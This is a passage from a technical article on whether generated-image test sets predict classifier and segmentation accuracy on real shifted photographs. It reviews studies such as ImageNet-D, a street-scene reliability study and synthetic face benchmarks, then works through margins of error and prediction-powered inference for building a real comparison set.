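| MNASNet | 81.7 | 74.3 | 92.2 | 67.2 |

Before the further training, the rank correlation between real and generated accuracy is 0.95 over all 17 models. The accuracies themselves agree less well, with models scoring between 1.8 and 9.1 points lower on generated images. ViT-Base and DenseNet-121, for example, are less than a point apart on real images but more than six points apart on generated ones. Among seven models whose real accuracies are within 1.3 points of each other, the rank correlation is only about 0.53. Sampling error explains part of this lower correlation, since even 10,000 test images barely separate models that close in accuracy.

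After the models were trained further on generated images, their scores on such images were nearly useless for predicting their scores on real photographs. ConvNeXtV2-Base and ViT-Base scored within 0.05 points of each other on generated images but 21 points apart on real ones. The 17 models still ranked in mostly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of about 0.81.

CIFAR-10's test images have no intended shift, so the 0.95 shows only that models that classify ordinary photographs well also classify ordinary generated images well. Scores on a test set built for a shift should predict accuracy on real shifted photographs better than ordinary accuracy does. Otherwise, the builder could have used the ordinary test set.

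Zhang and colleagues report scores for ten classifiers on ImageNet, ImageNet-D and ObjectNet, which allow a rough check of this kind. ObjectNet's photographs are real, but their shifts (odd rooms, rotations and viewpoints) only partly match those in ImageNet-D (backgrounds, textures and materials).

| Models compared | Rank correlation of ImageNet with ObjectNet | Rank correlation of ImageNet-D with ObjectNet |
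|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| The seven that are not CLIP models | 1.00 | 0.43 |

ImageNet-D shows that the three CLIP models are much more robust than the others, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy does not. Among the other seven, ImageNet accuracy gives exactly the same ranking as ObjectNet, and ImageNet-D's ranking agrees with ObjectNet's considerably less. This is probably partly because ImageNet-D selects hard images, which leaves those seven models with scores between 8 and 13 per cent. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but generated images seem better at exposing a large difference in robustness than at ranking similar models.

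### Street scenes

The most direct comparison uses a different task. In semantic segmentation, a model labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or sky. The usual score for a class is

IoU = correctly labelled pixels / (correctly labelled + wrongly included + missed)

and averaging over the classes gives the mean IoU.

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues tested 40 models trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs, to see how well the models' scores on generated pictures of fog, rain, snow, night and India predicted their scores on real ones. They added ControlNet, a network that makes a generator follow a given layout, to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained it on Cityscapes photographs and their label maps. Then they gave it label maps from the Cityscapes validation set and prompts ending in phrases such as "in snow".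 The label maps also served as the correct answers, so nobody had to label the new pictures. The method used no real photographs of the shifted conditions.

For each condition, the table shows how strongly three sets of scores correlated with the scores on real photographs of that condition. SDXL is a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

| Condition | Ordinary Cityscapes photographs | Generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Generated with SDXL |
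|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

For snow and night, the generated pictures were much better predictors than ordinary photographs. At night, the correlation across 40 models was 0.85 for the generated pictures (95 per cent interval roughly 0.73 to 0.92) and 0.39 for ordinary photographs (0.09 to 0.63), so the advantage is unlikely to be chance, although the true intervals are wider because many of the models share designs. For fog and India, the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 offered no advantage over the researchers' existing test set.

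The generated pictures were a poorer guide to level, as the scores of four models in snow show.

| Model | Ordinary photographs (mean IoU, %) | Generated snow (%) | Real snow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 43.9 | 57.3 |
| SETR | 76.9 | 46.5 | 61.7 |

The four models rank in the same order on generated snow as on real snow, but not on ordinary photographs. However, SETR scores 15 points lower on generated snow than on real snow, while MobileNet scores only 2 points lower. The gap between the best and worst models is 12 points on generated snow and 25 points on real snow. Generated snow was harder than real snow in this study, but generated weather was easier than real weather in the OOD-CV comparison, so someone building a test set can't assume that generated images will be consistently harder or easier than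 real ones.

A good average can also hide classes for which results on generated images poorly predict results on real photographs. According to the supplement to *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), the correlation for cars was between 0.61 and 0.78 in every condition, but it was 0.03 for walls in fog and −0.16 for bicycles in India. The researchers note that bicycles are rare in the Indian scenes, so their score may be mostly noise. Even so, a developer would have no evidence that the generated test works for cyclists.

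Checking the generated images by hand improved predictions of how models would score on real photographs. In a related experiment, the team painted unfamiliar objects, such as armchairs and giraffes, into street photographs and measured how well the models detected them. On one standard measure, scores on all 23,040 images had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on real photographs of unexpected objects. The correlation rose to 0.84 when the team used only the 656 most realistic images.

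These results are more encouraging than those of Taori and colleagues, who found in 2020, as Loiseau and colleagues summarise it, that robustness to synthetic shifts such as noise and blur hardly carried over to natural ones. Loiseau and colleagues' fog results support this for simple corruptions. Scores on Cityscapes photographs with algorithmic fog from ImageNet-C had a correlation of 0.70 with scores in real fog, compared with 0.78 for unaltered photographs and 0.82 for a simulator based on the physics of fog. The 2020 finding is a good reason to distrust simple corruptions, but it came before diffusion generators and doesn't settle how well they work.

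Generated images can also help to adjust a model's confidence. Loiseau and colleagues used them for temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches how often it is right. For each model, they chose a separate constant for each class using generated images, then measured the result on real photographs. Confidence became more accurate for 72.5 per cent of the models on Indian streets and for all of them in rain. Choosing the constant on real photographs of the same conditions worked better, even with only one constant per model.

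### Faces and medical images

In face verification, a model decides whether two pictures show the same person. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, 17 of them trained on real faces, on twelve synthetic collections and seven real ones. They measured how closely each synthetic collection's ranking of the models matched the rankings from the real collections, averaged over four error measures. The two best, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had mean rank correlations of 0.87 with the real collections, nearly as high as those among the real collections themselves. ControlFace10k, which its makers designed for evaluation, had a correlation of −0.52, so it tended to rank the better models lower.

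Ordinary correlation can be high even when two test sets rank models differently. On one of the four measures, scores on the SynMulti-PIE collection had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on real photographs, but a rank correlation of −0.10. This can happen if a few very weak models score badly on both sets while the order of the others is almost random. Test-set builders should therefore report both kinds of correlation and plot the individual models.

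Similarity to real images is a poor substitute for this comparison. The collections with very high FID scores, meaning they differed greatly from real faces, were all bad at ranking models. But CemiFace, whose FID scores were lower than Vec2Face's, had a rank correlation of only 0.65. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that a low FID is necessary but not sufficient.

Apart from the chest X-ray and mammogram study described earlier, the evidence from medicine is indirect. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), four embryologists graded real and generated images of early embryos. They were more accurate on the generated images and agreed with each other more often, apparently because those images showed the features of each grade more clearly. This result is about human graders, but such images might also be too easy for a classifier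 for the same reason.

### Whether training gains carry over

Another check is to train a model on generated images and see whether it also improves on real ones. Zhang and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 and generated images that their surrogate models had classified correctly. As a control, they trained another copy with extra ImageNet photographs instead.

| Extra training images | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
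|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Generated images | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

The generated images raised accuracy by 19.26 points on ImageNet-D and by 4.61 points on ObjectNet. Extra photographs alone raised ObjectNet accuracy by 3.27 points, so the generated images' advantage there was only 1.34 points. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the published scores don't include margins for variation between training runs.

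Much of the ResNet-18's 19-point gain on ImageNet-D probably came from learning how Stable Diffusion draws things, or from seeing the same backgrounds and materials in training. If the model had failed mainly because it couldn't recognise objects in strange surroundings, learning to recognise them there should have helped more on ObjectNet, where a chair may lie in a bathroom. However, ObjectNet also includes upside-down objects and odd camera angles, which the model couldn't learn from the generated images. A better test would use real photographs of objects with the backgrounds and materials found in ImageNet-D.

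### Collecting a real comparison set

A builder can check a generated test set against labelled real photographs from the conditions of interest. For a ski resort's cameras, these would be photographs drawn at random from those cameras on snowy days. At least two people should label each photograph without seeing any classifier's answer.

The set can be fairly small. With n independent photographs and an accuracy of A, the 95 per cent margin of error is

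1.96 · √[ A(1 − A) / n ]

For 400 photographs and an accuracy of 75 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.042, or 4.2 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs. If the 400 come from only 20 cameras, the model will tend to get photographs from the same camera right or wrong together. With 20 photographs per camera and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same camera, the margin grows to about 7.2 points. For the same total, using more cameras and fewer photographs from each gives a smaller margin.

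The first check compares the classifier's accuracy on the two sets. If it scores 83 per cent on 5,000 generated images and 75 per cent on the 400 photographs, the generated set overstates its accuracy by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If it instead scores 77 per cent on the generated images, the two results seem to agree, but its accuracy on real photographs could still be 71 per cent. The builder should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

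To check the accuracy drop as well, the builder needs real photographs from the same cameras in clear weather. If the model scores 85 per cent on 400 clear photographs and 75 per cent on 400 snowy ones, the drop is 10 points, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. That is enough to show that snow has an effect, but not to measure it precisely.

The second comparison is of ranks, and it needs at least ten or so models, including some of similar accuracy. Testing them all on the same photographs helps. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 40 of the 400 photographs, and the reverse on 20. A leads by 5 points, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Smaller leads will often be too uncertain to show which model is better, and this limits how well any generated set can appear to predict the ranks. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and the sampling errors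 are independent, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.68 with scores from 400 photographs. The ordinary test set should be compared in the same way, as it was in the street-scene study, to show whether the generated images add anything.

A builder who adjusts the prompts or filters until the generated scores match those on the photographs shouldn't report that match as evidence. It is safer to make the adjustments using half the photographs and keep the other half for one final comparison, though with 200 photographs the margin of error is 6 points.

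The last step is to repeat the test with a second generator. In the street-scene study, changing from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL raised the correlation for India from 0.71 to 0.93 and slightly lowered it for snow. Those two generators belong to one family, so a pair from different developers would be a stronger test. If the models rank differently on the two generators' images, the ranking depends on the generator, and the builder shouldn't report it as a finding about snow. If the two rankings match each other but not the ranking on real photographs, both sets of generated images probably lack the same difficulties found in the photographs.

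### Why generated images can't replace the photographs

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. It seems to offer a way to make do with fewer photographs. Write r_i = 1 if the classifier is right on labelled photograph i, and g(x) = 1 if its answer on picture x matches that of a stronger model. The estimated accuracy is

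Â = (1/N) · Σ_j g(x_j) + (1/n) · Σ_i [ r_i − g(x_i) ]

The first average, over N unlabelled photographs, is somewhat wrong because the stronger model makes mistakes. The second, over n labelled photographs, corrects for those mistakes. With 400 labelled photographs, 10,000 unlabelled ones, and r and g differing on 8 per cent of the labelled ones, the margin falls from 4.2 points to about 2.9.

The correction is valid because both samples come from the same distribution, so the average mistake in one is a fair estimate of the average mistake in the other. If the builder computes the first sum on generated images, the two distributions differ, and a correction measured on photographs doesn't account for how much easier or harder the generated images are.

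The builder could measure that gap directly and subtract it, but then

Â = A_gen + (A_real − A_gen) = A_real

where A_real is the accuracy on the 400 photographs. The generated images cancel out, and the margin is still 4.2 points.

Generated images can contribute only if each one is paired with a particular photograph, like the counterparts that Odunlami and colleagues made. Then g would record whether the classifier is right on the counterpart. If success is about equally variable on the two kinds of image, the formula gives a smaller margin only when the correlation between success on a photograph and success on its counterpart is above one half. The builder would also need thousands more photographs, drawn at random from the same cameras, to make the counterparts from. It would usually be simpler to run the classifier and the stronger model directly on those photographs.
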